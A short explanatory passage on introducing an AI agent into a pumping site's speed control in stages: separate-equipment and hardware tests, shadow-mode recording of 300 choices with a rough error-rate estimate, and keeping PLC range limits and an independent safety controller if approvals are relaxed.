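The pumping site could build up to autonomy in stages. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise testing an AI system on separate equipment, then with real hardware connected, before putting it into production. After those tests, the agent could record the speed it would have chosen while the operators make the actual changes. If none of 300 recorded choices were unacceptable, the true rate of bad choices would probably be below 1%. At two choices a day, collecting 300 would take five months.

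Such a record covers normal operation and is weak evidence of how the agent would behave when someone is trying to mislead it. If the owner then drops the approval step for small changes, the PLC's range limits and the independent safety controller have to stay in place.
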